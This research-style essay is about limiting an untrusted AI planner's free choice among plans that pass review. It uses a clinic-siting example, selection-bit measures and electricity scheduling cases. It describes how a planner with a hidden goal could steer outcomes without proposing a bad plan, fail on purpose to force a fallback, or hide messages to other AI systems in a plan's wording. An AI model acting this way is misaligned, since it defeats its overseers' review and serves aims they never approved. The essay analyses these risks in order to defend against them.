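# Removing a planner's free choice among acceptable plans: canonical outputs, tie-breaking rules and random selection

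## What a planner still decides after its plans pass review

An AI planner searches for ways to carry out a task and proposes plans for people or other systems to accept or reject. An organisation that does not fully trust its planner can require someone to check each plan before it is carried out. But most sizeable tasks have a great many acceptable plans, and the planner chooses which of them the reviewer sees. If the planner has aims of its own, it can use that choice to serve them without ever proposing a plan the reviewer should refuse. Several methods remove this choice. Some use a rule fixed in advance to determine the plan, while others select one at random, and most make the plan somewhat worse.

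### Six clinics, twenty sites

Suppose a city wants to build six new clinics, has twenty possible sites, and can open one clinic every six months. A plan consists of six sites and the order in which they open. There are 38,760 ways to choose the sites and 720 ways to order them, so there are about 27.9 million plans. The health department will approve any plan that stays within budget, puts nine in ten residents within half an hour of a clinic, and sends no clinic more patients a day than it can see. If one plan in a thousand meets those conditions (all these numbers are invented), the department would approve any of nearly 28,000 plans, of which it will read perhaps five.

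Suppose that a property developer owns the land around four of the twenty sites, and that the AI system drawing up the plans favours this developer, whether through tampering or an accident of training. If the developer's sites are neither better nor worse than the others at meeting the department's conditions, about 86 of the passing plans use all four. A passing plan picked at random would include 1.2 of the developer's sites on average, and all four about once in 323 tries. The AI system can submit one of those 86 plans every time, and the department will correctly find that the budget, travel times and patient numbers meet its conditions.

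In this story the AI system is the *planner* and the health department is the *reviewer*, though software can also fill that role. The *approved set* is all the plans that would pass, nearly 28,000 here, whether or not anyone has written them down. The *candidate list* is the handful the planner puts forward. Favouring the developer is a *hidden goal*, which means anything the planner favours outside its assigned task. *Steering* is the planner's power to move the outcome toward a hidden goal through its choice among approved plans. The size of that choice, measured in selection bits, limits how much information the choice can carry.

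Real siting problems can also have several acceptable plans. In *Optimizing health facility location for universal health care*, Flores, Tonato and colleagues (2021) modelled primary care facilities in a Philippine city and got several candidate sets of locations, depending on the settings they chose for equity and efficiency. *Reducing healthcare access inequities in West Java through forecasting and location-allocation models* describes three models for Bandung. One maximises the demand covered, another minimises patients' travel time, and the third combines the two with weights that the user sets. The modellers offered the results to the provincial health office as a range of scenarios so that the office could decide what mattered most. If an AI planner had set the weights itself and delivered one map, it would have made that decision for the office, possibly without anyone noticing that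 there was a decision to make.

Even with an agreed objective, a large number of plans may score almost the same. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that, in running electricity grids, the differences can be considerably smaller than the uncertainty in the problem itself. The technique in its title searches for these near-equal plans so that a human decision-maker can choose among them on grounds that are hard to write as mathematics, such as political favour, the paper's example. A planner that makes this choice itself can likewise apply its own preferences.

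A planner can only steer the decisions that vary among the plans that pass review. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) distinguishes "must-haves", the investments common to all near-optimal plans, from "must-avoids", which appear in none. If every passing clinic plan includes the site by the main bus station, the planner has no say over that site.

### Approval and motive

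A reviewer judges the plan, not the planner's reason for offering it. An honest planner that happened on one of the 86 plans would submit exactly the same document as a planner working for the developer, so the reviewer cannot distinguish the two by reading the document more carefully.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much harm an AI's report can do while passing every available check. They imagine a risky treatment that 40% of patients need. The person in charge gives an AI one extra attribute that splits the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, asks how the attribute relates to need, and then treats any group in which the reported chance of need is at least one half. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group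 do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything already known, and the person in charge treats the whole larger group, where nobody needs it. With a payoff of 1 for each correct treatment and −1 for each mistaken one, the average payoff per patient is −0.6, compared with 0.4 under an honest report and zero if the person had ignored the AI and treated nobody.

Fudenberg and Liang consider the worst case, an AI whose goal is to do as much damage as possible and which must lie to do it. The clinic planner is less alarming in its aims but harder to catch, because it doesn't need to lie. Every figure in its plan can be true, so even a reviewer who could verify everything would find nothing to object to.

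A single plan of this kind gives little reason to worry, since the city still gets six decent clinics. There is more reason when many cities use the same planner. If two hundred cities use it and the developer has similar holdings in each, they will build 800 clinics beside the developer's land, where random choice would have put about 240, and no city's reviewer would see anything odd. There is also more reason to worry when the hidden goal concerns something the review conditions leave out, such as who controls the patient records.

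All the methods for limiting steering depend on review to remove harmful plans. A rule or lottery that selects from a list containing a sabotaged plan may well select it. The working assumption throughout is therefore that review catches plainly harmful plans, and the concern is the choice among the rest. This assumption is optimistic when the planner is much more capable than the reviewer. Where it fails, removing the planner's choice still makes it harder for the planner to aim for one particular bad plan, but it can't make the bad plans safe.

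### Designs that separate proposing from deciding

One response to an untrusted planner is to restrict it to planning. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against handing a large task to a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. In his alternative, people prompt a variety of generative models with a goal, and the models produce a variety of plans. Separate critics compare the plans and help people select one, and most proposals are discarded. Other systems then carry out the selected plan in small steps, with budgets, schedules and monitoring. Drexler allows that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any of these roles.

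A planner has much less influence when it cannot act on its own plan and must compete with others. Suppose five planners each submit one clinic plan, only one of them favours the developer, and the critics find all five equally good. The biased planner then wins one time in five, and the expected number of the developer's sites drops from 4 to about 1.8, not far above the 1.2 expected from a planner indifferent to the developer. This assumes the other four planners are indifferent. Five copies of one model, or five models with much the same training, could share the same bias, and competition would then not reduce it. Drexler emphasises deliberate diversity for a related reason, since he thinks it makes collusion among AI systems fragile, but a shared bias differs from collusion in that it needs no coordination.

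Drexler's view of explanations also does little to limit steering. In a later comment, he writes that interpretability matters for proposals but less for the processes that develop them, and that evaluators should favour proposals with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. This seems right for catching bad plans, but steering happens in the process, when the planner chooses one good plan over thousands of others. An explanation that survives scrutiny shows that the plan is good, and a competent planner could write one for practically any plan in the approved set. It could point out, for example, that one plan reaches the poorest district first or that another comes in two percent under budget.

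A reader commenting on Drexler's proposal suggested a stricter test, which is to give ten or twenty other systems the same task and check that none of them proposes a significantly different plan, on the theory that rational agents with the same information should agree. In the clinic city, this test would raise an alarm nearly every time, because 28,000 plans pass review and twenty honest planners have no reason to choose the same one. The test becomes useful once the task and the published rules determine a single answer.

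In December 2022, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed a more formal design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates three activities: modeling the world and recording what the people affected want, planning against that model, and acting. Within planning, a learning algorithm searches for policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that perform well under various weightings of those wants. A "bargaining solver" then calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. Any random numbers used in the selection come from a verifiable public source such as drand. The stakeholders then receive reports on the chosen policy and on what would happen without it, and decide by something like a weighted vote whether to deploy it.

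Here a published procedure makes the final selection, which goes further than Drexler's critics do. The proposer still influences the outcome in two ways. First, the solver can only bargain over policies that the search has found, so if the search never found a plan without the developer's sites, the chosen plan would include them however the bargaining went. Second, the top-level policy only sets goals for the lower-level policies that do the detailed work, so a city that approves "open the riverside clinic in March" has not yet approved a contractor.

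### What became of the architecture

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the draft calling it largely outdated and pointing readers to Safeguarded AI, the programme he had started at ARIA, a British public research funder. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), centres on a "gatekeeper". AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, and human teams audit the model. A powerful AI system then searches for a proof that the proposed controller or plan meets the specification. The proof goes to a checker simple enough for people to verify. Nobody needs to trust the system that found the proof, however capable it is, because the checker will reject a wrong one.

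This is a much stronger kind of review than a health department could manage, but it is still review. The specifications Dalrymple has in mind are typically bounds, such as an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Many plans can meet such a limit. If all 28,000 clinic plans do, a flawless proof for one of them doesn't show why the planner chose that one to prove. Writing more of the city's wishes into the specification shrinks the approved set, so the programme's work on drawing out what people want also bears on steering to that extent. But only a very full specification would shrink the set to a single plan.

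The programme has since moved away from the gatekeeper as its main goal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had dropped the machine-learning strand because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities by default. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, reported in a new thesis, again titled *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had gone from that strand to verification tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. As of late November 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. It runs until the end of 2027. Ammann still lists healthcare delivery among the possible applications, and describes planning tools whose recommendations carry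 checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. If the city used such a tool, it would still have to choose which of the guaranteed plans to build.

### Taking the choice away

Any method of settling the choice among acceptable plans has to be judged both by how much steering it removes and by how much it lowers plan quality, because a city can remove all steering by switching the planner off. Fudenberg and Liang find the same tension in their medical setting, where the only control is how much of the population the AI's information can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that marks out 1% of them, it can cause the mistreatment of at most that 1%, but an honest AI can also improve treatment only for that 1%.

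The most direct method is to require the best plan under a fixed score. Before planning starts, the city publishes a rule for scoring plans, perhaps by average travel time with a penalty for late openings, and it accepts only the plan that scores best. If exactly one plan does, that is the canonical plan, the same whoever computes it, and the planner has nothing left to choose. The city then needs to check that the planner returned that plan. For hard problems, it may have to accept any plan within a small margin of the best possible score, which gives the planner some choice again.

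Several plans may also tie for the best score. A tie-breaking rule, set in advance, picks one of them. For example, the city might number its sites and take the tied plan whose list of numbers comes first. The chosen plan still has the best score, but the rule can discard a plan people would have preferred for reasons the score leaves out.

A uniform draw gives every approved plan on a list the same chance of being chosen. The planner cannot influence the draw, but if it wrote the list, it still decided which plans could be drawn. The city should expect a typical plan from the list, not the best one. Quantilizers are designed to recover some of the lost quality by drawing at random from only the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution, such as the plans that careful human planners would propose.

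## Measuring how far the planner's choice can steer the outcome

Before a city adopts a scoring rule or a lottery, it should know how far the planner can steer the outcome. The crudest measure is the logarithm of the number of plans the planner can choose between. A more useful measure is how much further the planner can advance its hidden goal by choosing among the approved plans than it would if one were picked at random.

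### Selection bits

A planner choosing among N options has log₂ N selection bits. Two options give 1 bit, 1,024 give 10, and the clinic planner, with nearly 28,000 passing plans, has 14.8.

This number limits how much information the choice can carry about anything the planner knows or wants. Write T for the choice, K for everything inside the planner that might influence it, and pᵢ for the chance, as it looks to someone who doesn't know K, that the planner picks option i. That person's uncertainty about T is the entropy H(T), the average of log₂(1/pᵢ). Learning K would lower the uncertainty to some smaller amount H(T|K), and the information that T carries about K is the size of the drop, H(T) − H(T|K). Since H(T|K) can't be negative, the information is at most H(T). The logarithm curve bends downward, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

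H(T) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) ≤ log₂(Σ pᵢ × 1/pᵢ) ≤ log₂ N

The last sum adds 1 for each option the planner might pick, so it is at most N. The planner reaches the limit only if K fully determines its choice and all N options are equally likely to someone who doesn't know K.

The number of possible sequences of choices is the product of the number of options at each decision, so the total in bits is the sum of the bits from each decision. Twenty decisions with eight options each allow 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, different sequences, so the planner has 60 bits, 3 from each decision. Adapting later choices to earlier ones doesn't raise the total, because the planner still ends up with one of the same sequences. The two hundred cities that use the same clinic planner together give it about 2,950 bits, enough to encode some 370 characters of ordinary text.

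Bits can also measure how much of the planner's choice a particular result uses up. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the outcomes that an optimiser would rank at least as high as the one it got, dividing by the number of possible outcomes, and converting that fraction to bits. One in 323 passing clinic plans includes all four of the developer's sites, so getting all four takes 8.3 bits. The planner has about 6.4 bits left for choosing among the 86 plans that include all four, and could use that choice to open the developer's sites early.

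### Counting effects instead of plans

Selection bits don't measure how much a choice matters. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world survives, and setting it takes one bit. A planner that can word the same clinic plan in 4,096 ways has 12 bits of choice, but none of them affects where the clinics go. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is. One commenter describes a problem where half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit is enough to get one of those, and another hundred bits can raise the score by at most 0.01.

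Rewordings are the easier problem to fix, by grouping plans according to what they do. Researchers already count this way when they measure "empowerment", the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what happens afterwards. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. Counting actions gives 6.6 bits. If the agent picked actions at random, they would carry only 0.08 bits into the result, because it would nearly always get the common outcome. But an agent that chooses deliberately can produce either outcome, so the right figure for an untrusted planner is 1 bit.

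When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gets this result by keeping one action sequence for each reachable state and ignoring the rest. The same procedure works for plans once someone has decided which differences between them count. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts whole trajectories, so two routes to the same end state remain distinct. For example, two plans that open the same six clinics in a different order reach the same end state. The developer may not care which plan the city follows, but a resident whose clinic opens two and a half years later under one of them would.

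Research on automated planning uses a similar method. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes the problem of finding all plans up to a cost limit while counting equivalent plans as one. Plans can be considered equivalent if they contain the same actions in any order. A variant also leaves out a plan if another plan uses only a subset of its actions, which removes plans with unnecessary actions. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) adds that the order of some actions can matter.

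Grouping plans by their sites can change the conclusion about whether the planner can favour the developer, as well as the number of bits. Opening order matters to the health department if an early clinic has to see too many patients until its neighbours open. Suppose instead that the department judged only the finished network, and one set of sites in a thousand passed. About 39 sets would pass, each with 720 possible opening orders, so the planner would have 5.3 bits of choice over the sites instead of 14.8. The planner would still have nearly 28,000 documents to choose from, but there is only about an 11% chance that any of them would include all four of the developer's sites.

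The grouping depends on a list of effects that somebody has to write. In the method used by *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), each feature of interest becomes one dimension of a grid, and the diversity of a set of plans is the number of distinct cells they occupy. If nobody lists control of the patient records as a feature, two plans that differ only in that respect fall into the same cell, and the count leaves out a choice the planner cares about. It is worth counting every distinct document as well. The result is usually far too high, but it avoids this error and includes differences in wording that change nothing in the city but could carry a 12-bit message to another AI system that reads the plan.

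### The gain in the hidden goal

The planner's gain from choosing freely is the average hidden-goal value of the plan it would choose minus the average over the approved set. Neither count measures this gain. In the clinic city, where the hidden-goal value is the number of the developer's sites in the plan, the gain is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8.

To compare methods, suppose there are 1,000 approved plans, each with a quality score that the city cares about and a hidden-goal value that only the planner cares about. All these numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A randomly chosen plan averages 0 on both. A planner that chooses freely takes the plan with the highest hidden-goal value, which averages about 3.24. The quality of that plan still averages 0, so the reviewer sees no drop in quality on average.

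The figure of 3.24 comes from the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for the expected maximum of n draws, given in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For small n, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half that distance, which for 10 plans is 3.078 / 2, or 1.54.

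| Approved plans | Selection bits | Average hidden value of the planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

Going from 10 plans to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. One plan in 44 has a hidden value above 2, one in 741 has a value above 3, and one in about 31,600 has a value above 4. Each further increase of 1 in the gain requires multiplying the number of plans by a larger factor than the last.

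*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected maximum of the N hidden values is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For any positive number δ, the exponential e^(δx) of a hidden value x averages e^(δ²/2). The largest of the N exponentials is at most their sum, so it averages at most N·e^(δ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the highest hidden value averages at most (ln N)/δ + δ/2. This bound is smallest when δ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

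For 1,000 plans, the limit is 3.72. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a correction term that lowers the estimate to 3.27, and notes that independent draws are the worst case for large N. If the plans are slight variants of one layout, so that their hidden values are correlated, the planner gains less from having 1,000 to choose from.

A theorem about data analysis connects bits to gain more generally. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) consider an analyst who looks at the data before deciding which result to report. They prove that the reported result exceeds its true value, on average, by at most σ√(2I), where σ is the scale of the noise and I is the information that the analyst's choice carries about the noise, measured with natural logarithms. The same bound applies to a planner's choice of plan, with hidden-goal values in place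 of the noise. In bits, the average gain is at most about 1.18 standard deviations times the square root of the information in the choice, so quadrupling the bits doubles the limit.

The theorem also covers planners that don't always take their favourite plan. For example, a planner might pick at random from its 100 favourite plans out of 1,000 to make its choices look less regular. Its choice then carries only 3.3 bits of information about the hidden values, but the planner still gains about 1.75, more than half of what it would gain by always taking its favourite.

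The square root limits the planner's gain only within a single decision. Over 20 separate decisions with eight options (three bits) each, the planner gains about 1.42 standard deviations per decision, or 28.5 in total. If all 60 bits went into one decision with the same spread of hidden values, the gain could not exceed 9.1 standard deviations. When the stakes are similar, a long series of small choices therefore deserves more attention than one choice from an enormous list.

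Assuming a bell curve can also understate the gain. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 plans has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the planner something it wants badly, such as control of the patient records, and is otherwise worth nothing to it. There is a 63% chance that at least one plan does so, and a planner with a free choice will take it. Its average gain is then about 20 standard deviations. Using the 3.24 figure for a real task therefore assumes that no approved plan is worth far more to the planner than the rest.

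### Counting and sampling the approved set

Finding the selection bits for a real task requires counting its plans. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents Planalyst, a tool that counts plans without listing them. It translates a planning task into a logical formula that has exactly one solution for each plan up to a chosen length, then compiles the formula into a form that makes counting fast. Counting is thought to be much harder than finding one plan (it is #P-complete, while finding a plan of limited length is NP-complete), and the compilation can fail on large tasks.

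The Planalyst experiments covered 1,094 benchmark tasks, with half an hour for each. When plans could be no longer than the best lengths already known, Planalyst counted them for 335 tasks and K*, a planner that lists plans one by one, did so for 351. When plans could be 50% longer, Planalyst finished 170 tasks and K* finished 112. The largest counts exceeded 10²¹ plans, or about 70 bits. The median count rose from over a hundred to over a million as the length limit loosened, which raises the selection bits from about 7 to about 20. The comparison is rough because the solvers finished fewer tasks at the looser limit, but it suggests that a small allowance for longer plans can give a planner much more choice.

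The same work also looks for the actions that appear in some plans but not in all, which takes less computation. Speck and colleagues call these actions "facets". The planner can choose whether to include a facet, but it has no such choice with must-haves and must-avoids. Planalyst can also calculate the share of plans that contain a given action and draw plans uniformly at random. With a formal model of the clinic problem, the city could draw a thousand passing plans and compare the average number of the developer's sites in them, say 1.2, with the number in the plan the planner submitted.

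Planalyst has limits for this purpose. The experiments cover only tasks in which every action has the same cost, and it counts two orderings of the same actions as two plans. It also needs the review conditions in a formal language, which is a problem if approval depends on somebody's judgement.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user to judge plans. The simulated user scores every complete plan and accepts any that scores close to the best plan the original request allows, as long as it breaks none of the user's absolute rules. Because the score is a sum over categories such as flights and hotels, the researchers could count options within each category and combine the counts exactly. Travel tasks had a median of 1.2 × 10¹³ possible plans, of which the user would accept 0.06%. Shopping tasks had a median of 190,000,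 with 0.49% acceptable.

Multiplying those medians gives about 900 acceptable shopping plans, or 10 bits, and about 7 billion acceptable trips, or 33 bits. So the 1,000 plans of the standard example are realistic for a small shopping task but far too few for a holiday. These totals are rough, because the product of medians is not generally the median of the product. Ordinary shoppers may also accept more plans than these figures suggest, because the method for building the shopping tasks favoured simulated users who accept few. The simulated judgements look reasonable, since a majority of human participants agreed with them in 11 of 12 scenarios and split evenly in the other.

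The same study gives a reason to distrust counts based on written conditions. It weighted each plan by how clearly the user would accept or reject it. By that weighting, only 0.03% of the plans the user would have accepted for the median trip met the written request. Most of the plans that did meet the request, weighted the same way, were plans the user would have rejected. If a health department's written conditions match its actual judgement this badly, counting the plans that meet them won't show how many plans it would accept.

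Sampling can estimate the number of acceptable plans without written conditions. The city could draw clinic plans at random from all 27.9 million, have the reviewer judge each one, and multiply the pass rate by the total. If one plan in a thousand is acceptable, 10,000 judgements would yield about ten passes, and chance would put the estimate off by roughly a third, which is only about half a bit on a logarithmic scale. But the department will read perhaps five plans, far fewer than the 10,000 this method would need.

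Either way, the result is the number of plans that exist, but a planner with a weak search might find only fifty of them. A stronger planner might propose a plan outside the model, such as one that includes a twenty-first site. We also cannot tell from a count whether the planner has a hidden goal.

### Swapping a detail that should not matter

The city can test whether a planner steers the outcome by changing a detail that is irrelevant to the task and checking whether the planner's choices shift. It could write two versions of the clinic brief that differ only in which sites the developer owns, run the planner many times on each, and compare how often it picks the sites whose ownership differs.

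*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on 12 AI models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The tests compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others. When one item met one requirement fewer than another, the models that picked just one of the two usually picked the better item. But if the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, they picked the worse one a median of 68% of the time. The median fell to 2% when the better item came from the favoured site. When the researchers swapped the source labels but kept the titles and content fixed, every model selected an item more often under a favoured label.

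The models also largely agreed. For 10 of the 12 most common websites, no model favoured the site while another avoided it. Competing planners could therefore share a bias even if they came from different companies.

These tests measure a model's choices rather than its stated preferences, because the two may differ. For the same reason, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to perform the tasks they chose.

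A handful of runs would reveal a large bias, but detecting a small one takes many more. If the planner's clinic plans vary about as much as random approved ones, and its bias adds only 0.2 of a site on average, the city would need roughly 280 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The test also covers only the detail that someone thought to change. If nothing shifts, the model may simply not value one of the tested outcomes over the other, as Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Leakage*. It could still have a strong preference about something untested, such as who holds the patient records. And if the brief changes only the owners' names, a planner that recognises the developer's land from the map will choose the same sites both times and appear unbiased.

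## Requiring the best plan under a fixed score

Swapping details in the brief can reveal that a planner steers, but it doesn't stop the steering. The city can stop it by publishing a score in advance and requiring the planner to submit the one plan that scores best.

### The procedure

The city first writes the score. For the clinics, it could use the average time a resident travels to the nearest open clinic over the first three years, so that every month a district waits for its clinic makes the plan's score worse. The rule also has to specify the census, road map, time of day and rounding, because the planner can settle any detail left open in its own favour.

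The city then publishes the score and freezes it before planning starts. If officials can change the score after seeing plans, anyone who influences the change also influences the plan. For example, three revisions produce four versions of the score, and a planner whose advice decides which version is used has up to 2 bits of choice, even if each version has a single best plan.

The planner must take no part in writing or computing the score. If the score combines travel time with building cost, a planner that sets the weight between them can choose any plan that is best under some weight. If there are 40 such plans, it has 5.3 bits of choice. It could gain similar control by supplying the travel-time estimates. So the city computes the score itself, from data the planner did not help produce.

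Finally, the city requires the best-scoring plan that passes review, even when the planner has a good argument for another. The planner might correctly point out that the second-best plan is only four seconds slower and has better parking. But if the city accepts such arguments, the planner can choose to make them only for plans it likes.

The health department's three conditions are numerical, so the search can apply them directly. If officials also want to judge something no formula covers, they can go down the ranking from the top and stop at the first plan they approve, and the planner still has no choice because the ranking is fixed.

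The city must also decide in advance what happens if the planner returns nothing or the wrong plan. If the fallback is an old plan, the planner can choose between it and the best one by failing on purpose, which gives it 1 bit of free choice. In the standard example of 1,000 plans, a free choice between two of them is worth 0.56 standard deviations to the planner. Handing the job to a second planner is a better fallback, provided the two don't share a bias.

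### When nothing is left to choose

This procedure leaves the planner no choice if the score covers everything about the plan that matters, only one plan has the best score, and the city can confirm that the planner returned that plan.

Making the score cover everything in the plan is the hardest of these. Suppose each plan also names a company to run the patient records, and the score ignores that part. Then the planner can name any company in the best plan without changing its score. The city can add the choice of records company to the score, or it can take only the sites and opening dates from the planner and choose the company another way, such as by public tender. Taking only the sites and dates also removes the planner's choice of wording.

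If several plans tie for the best score, the city still needs a tie-breaking rule. A computer could confirm which plan is best by scoring all 27.9 million clinic plans, but then the city wouldn't need the planner. The method is more useful for problems with too many plans to enumerate, where proving that a plan is the best can be very difficult.

### Plans within the margin

On a large problem, a solver usually stops before it has proved that its plan is the best. It tracks the best plan found so far and a score that it has proved no plan can beat. It returns that plan when the plan's score is close enough to this limit or when time runs out. The city therefore has to accept plans that fall short of the best possible score by up to some margin, called the optimality gap.

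An honest planner submits the plan it has when it stops searching, but a planner with a hidden goal can keep searching, collect many plans inside the margin, and submit the one it prefers. In both cases, the city sees a plan inside the margin.

The standard example, with 1,000 approved plans whose quality and hidden-goal value are unrelated, shows how much this helps. Suppose the best plan scores 3.24, the average score for the best of 1,000, and the planner finds every plan within the margin.

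| Accepted shortfall from the best score | Plans within it, on average | Planner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 108 | 2.5 |
| Any | 1,000 | 3.24 |

Accepting a shortfall of one standard deviation excludes nearly 99% of the plans but still gives the planner half of what it would gain from a free choice. Solvers usually state the margin as a percentage of the total score, which can make it look smaller than it is. If 95% of the city's cost is the same under every plan, a 1% margin is a fifth of the part that varies.

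The city can improve on accepting every plan within a margin by running an ordinary solver and accepting the planner's plan only if it scores higher than the solver's, or by having several planners compete on score. A planner then risks losing if it passes over a higher-scoring plan for one it prefers. But a planner that searches much better than its rivals can still choose among all the plans that beat theirs.

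### Who profits from a near-optimal electricity schedule

In many electricity markets, an operator decides each day which generating units will run in each hour of the next day. The units' owners submit their costs and technical limits, such as the cost of starting a unit and how quickly its output can change. The operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets expected demand, so it scores schedules by cost, under a fixed rule that the owners know.

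If one company owns all the units, it has little reason to care which of several near-equal schedules the operator picks. Separate owners do care, because each is paid for what its own units produce. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson argued in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997) that central scheduling can then face difficulties that don't arise under single ownership. In *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), they studied a 17-unit system using demand data from Pacific Gas and Electric, and found that schedule changes that hardly affected total cost could significantly change the profits of individual units.

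Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, did a similar study with actual offers from 276 units in New England. They first produced eleven schedules with Lagrangian relaxation, an older method, varying only a setting that controls how fast the search's steps shrink. The cheapest schedule possible cost $8.07 million, and these eleven cost 0.53% to 1.82% more. Depending on the schedule, 109 to 141 units earned a different amount than they would have under the cheapest one.

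One unit would have lost $18,499 that day under the cheapest schedule. Under the other eleven, its result ranged from a loss of $1,183 to a profit of $4,187. Another unit didn't run in the cheapest schedule, but it ran in all the others and lost between $2,642 and $19,511. These profits and losses are based on the costs the owners stated, which may differ from their true costs. Most operators make extra payments to cover such losses. These payments reduced the average difference, but in each of the eleven schedules at least one unit's earnings still differed by more than $23,000 from its earnings under the cheapest.

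The researchers also tried branch and bound, a method that finds better and better schedules and can prove when it has reached the best. On a simplified version of the problem, the solver found five other schedules before the optimal one. The first cost only $398, or 0.005%, more than the optimal schedule. But it led to an electricity price of $114.95 per megawatt-hour in the eleventh hour of the day, compared with $59.72 under the optimal schedule. Two of the units had identical costs and limits. The optimal schedule treated them alike, but in each of the five earlier schedules only one of them ran.

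When Sioshansi and colleagues solved the operator's full model, these differences didn't shrink steadily as the solver approached the optimum, even with the extra payments included. A schedule 0.13% short of the best changed the units' earnings by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour, while a later one only 0.001% short changed them by 26 cents. So an operator that tightens its margin a hundredfold can't count on reducing how much the choice of schedule affects a particular owner.

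The schedules in these experiments differed because of a technical setting or because the solver had more time, not because anyone was favouring an owner. But a planner that favoured one owner could have picked whichever schedule suited that owner, and nobody could have detected this from the total cost. An operator could avoid this by publishing its solver, settings and stopping rule, which would together determine the schedule even if it wasn't optimal. The stopping rule would have to count steps instead of minutes, because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time.

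If a small change in the schedule can alter the owners' profits, they may also misstate their costs to get a schedule that favors them, a risk described in the 17-unit study. The clinic city can keep interested parties away from its travel-time data, but an electricity market depends on the owners to report their costs.

### One valid answer per question

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a similar requirement for AI systems that answer questions. They describe a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would have no goals of its own. They want each query to have exactly one valid probability. If several answers were equally correct, they argue, a hidden goal-seeking process inside the system could choose between them and so influence events. Like the clinic planner, it could do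 this without ever giving a wrong answer.

Normally there is only one valid answer. The system starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned before it sees any data, and updates it on a fixed body of data. The probability of y given x is then

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

The exception is a query that assumes something impossible, such as "How likely is the riverside clinic to be overcrowded if the city both builds it and doesn't build it?" Then P(x) and P(x and y) are both zero. Every answer satisfies P(x and y) = answer × P(x), so training can't penalise any of them.

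The proposed remedy is to reject contradictory queries. Bengio and colleagues would also let the system reject queries whose premise is very improbable, partly because small numerical errors can greatly change the answer. Suppose the premise has a probability of one in a million, and the premise and the outcome together have a probability of two in ten million. The right answer is 20%. If the system overestimates the joint probability by five in ten million, it will answer 70%.

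Self-fulfilling predictions can also have several right answers. Suppose a trusted AI forecaster announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 90%. If it had announced 5%, they would have stayed calm and the chance would have been 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, so a forecaster that can choose between them can largely decide whether the bank fails.

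The 2025 proposal avoids this by changing the question to what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. That question has one answer, but it may be wrong if people do read it. If the bank's risk is 20% without an announcement, and announcing 20% starts a run, the published figure is too low.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the requirement in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training objective is zero for a predictor that gives exactly the probabilities implied by the prior and the data, and positive for every other predictor. They also treat announcing a forecast as an action with its own effects. Users can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the announced figure is 5%, or if it is 90%, and each question has a single answer.

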